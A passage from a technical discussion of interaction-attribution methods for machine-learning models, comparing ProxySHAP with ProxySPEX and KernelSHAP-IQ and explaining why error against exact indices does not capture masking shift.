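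The $R^2$ tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX on language models use only a keep rate of one half. Repeating FIxLIP's comparison on them would only require varying the test masks, since the surrogates already exist.

### ProxySHAP and errors against exact indices

Thies and colleagues address a different question, namely how accurately a method estimates a chosen interaction index from a limited number of runs. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains boosted trees on the model's masked outputs, but it computes Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees. It can then correct for the trees' mistakes. Because these indices are linear, an interaction in the model equals the interaction in the trees plus the interaction in the difference between the two:

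$$I_S(v)=I_S(\hat v)+I_S(v-\hat v).$$

Here $\hat v$ is the trees' predicted output. The first term is exact, and the method estimates the second from the same masks. Without this correction, ProxySPEX and the simpler version of ProxySHAP describe interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model.

The experiments cover 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs. For inputs with at most 25 features, Thies and colleagues could run the model on every mask and calculate the exact interactions. For some larger inputs, they could calculate them from the model's structure. They measured the squared error of the estimates relative to the squared size of the true interactions, usually over 30 examples per dataset. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, which had been the best method for small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, which had been the best for large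 ones. In many cases its error was at least ten times smaller.

The correction usually improved scores for single features, and it improved scores for pairs when there were few features or many masks. For larger groups, it could make the estimates worse even with many masks. For Shapley interactions among up to $k$ features, the correction's variance grows at most in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$, where $m$ is the number of masks. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, it took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

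Many of the tabular datasets involve boosted-tree models, which may favour ProxySHAP because it is based on trees. But it also did well on language models, image models and other neural networks, so this can't explain all of its advantage.

ProxySHAP's default masks should also reduce mask-size shift in a removal test, because they give the surrogate at least some data on nearly complete texts as well as half-empty ones. ProxySHAP chooses the number of features to keep uniformly and then chooses which ones. For a 400-word text, about 2.5% of such masks remove between one and ten words, so 10,000 masks would include about 250 that do. At a keep rate of one half, there would be none.

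Error against an exact index does not measure the effect of masking shift, because the exact index is also computed from the model's outputs on masked inputs. For the earlier pair of networks that differed only in their random seed, a perfect estimator would return interactions of 1 and 1.6 with zero approximation error for both, even though training never determined part of each network's masked outputs.

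A better estimator still helps because it rules out sampling error as the reason two explanations disagree. Any remaining disagreement must come from the models, the replacement for missing words or the weights on the masks. To test whether an interaction also describes how the model treats ordinary text, researchers need outputs on ordinary text, such as the puzzle with its last sentence deleted. They could check an estimated interaction between two optional phrases in a prompt with four such texts, one for each combination of keeping or deleting the phrases.
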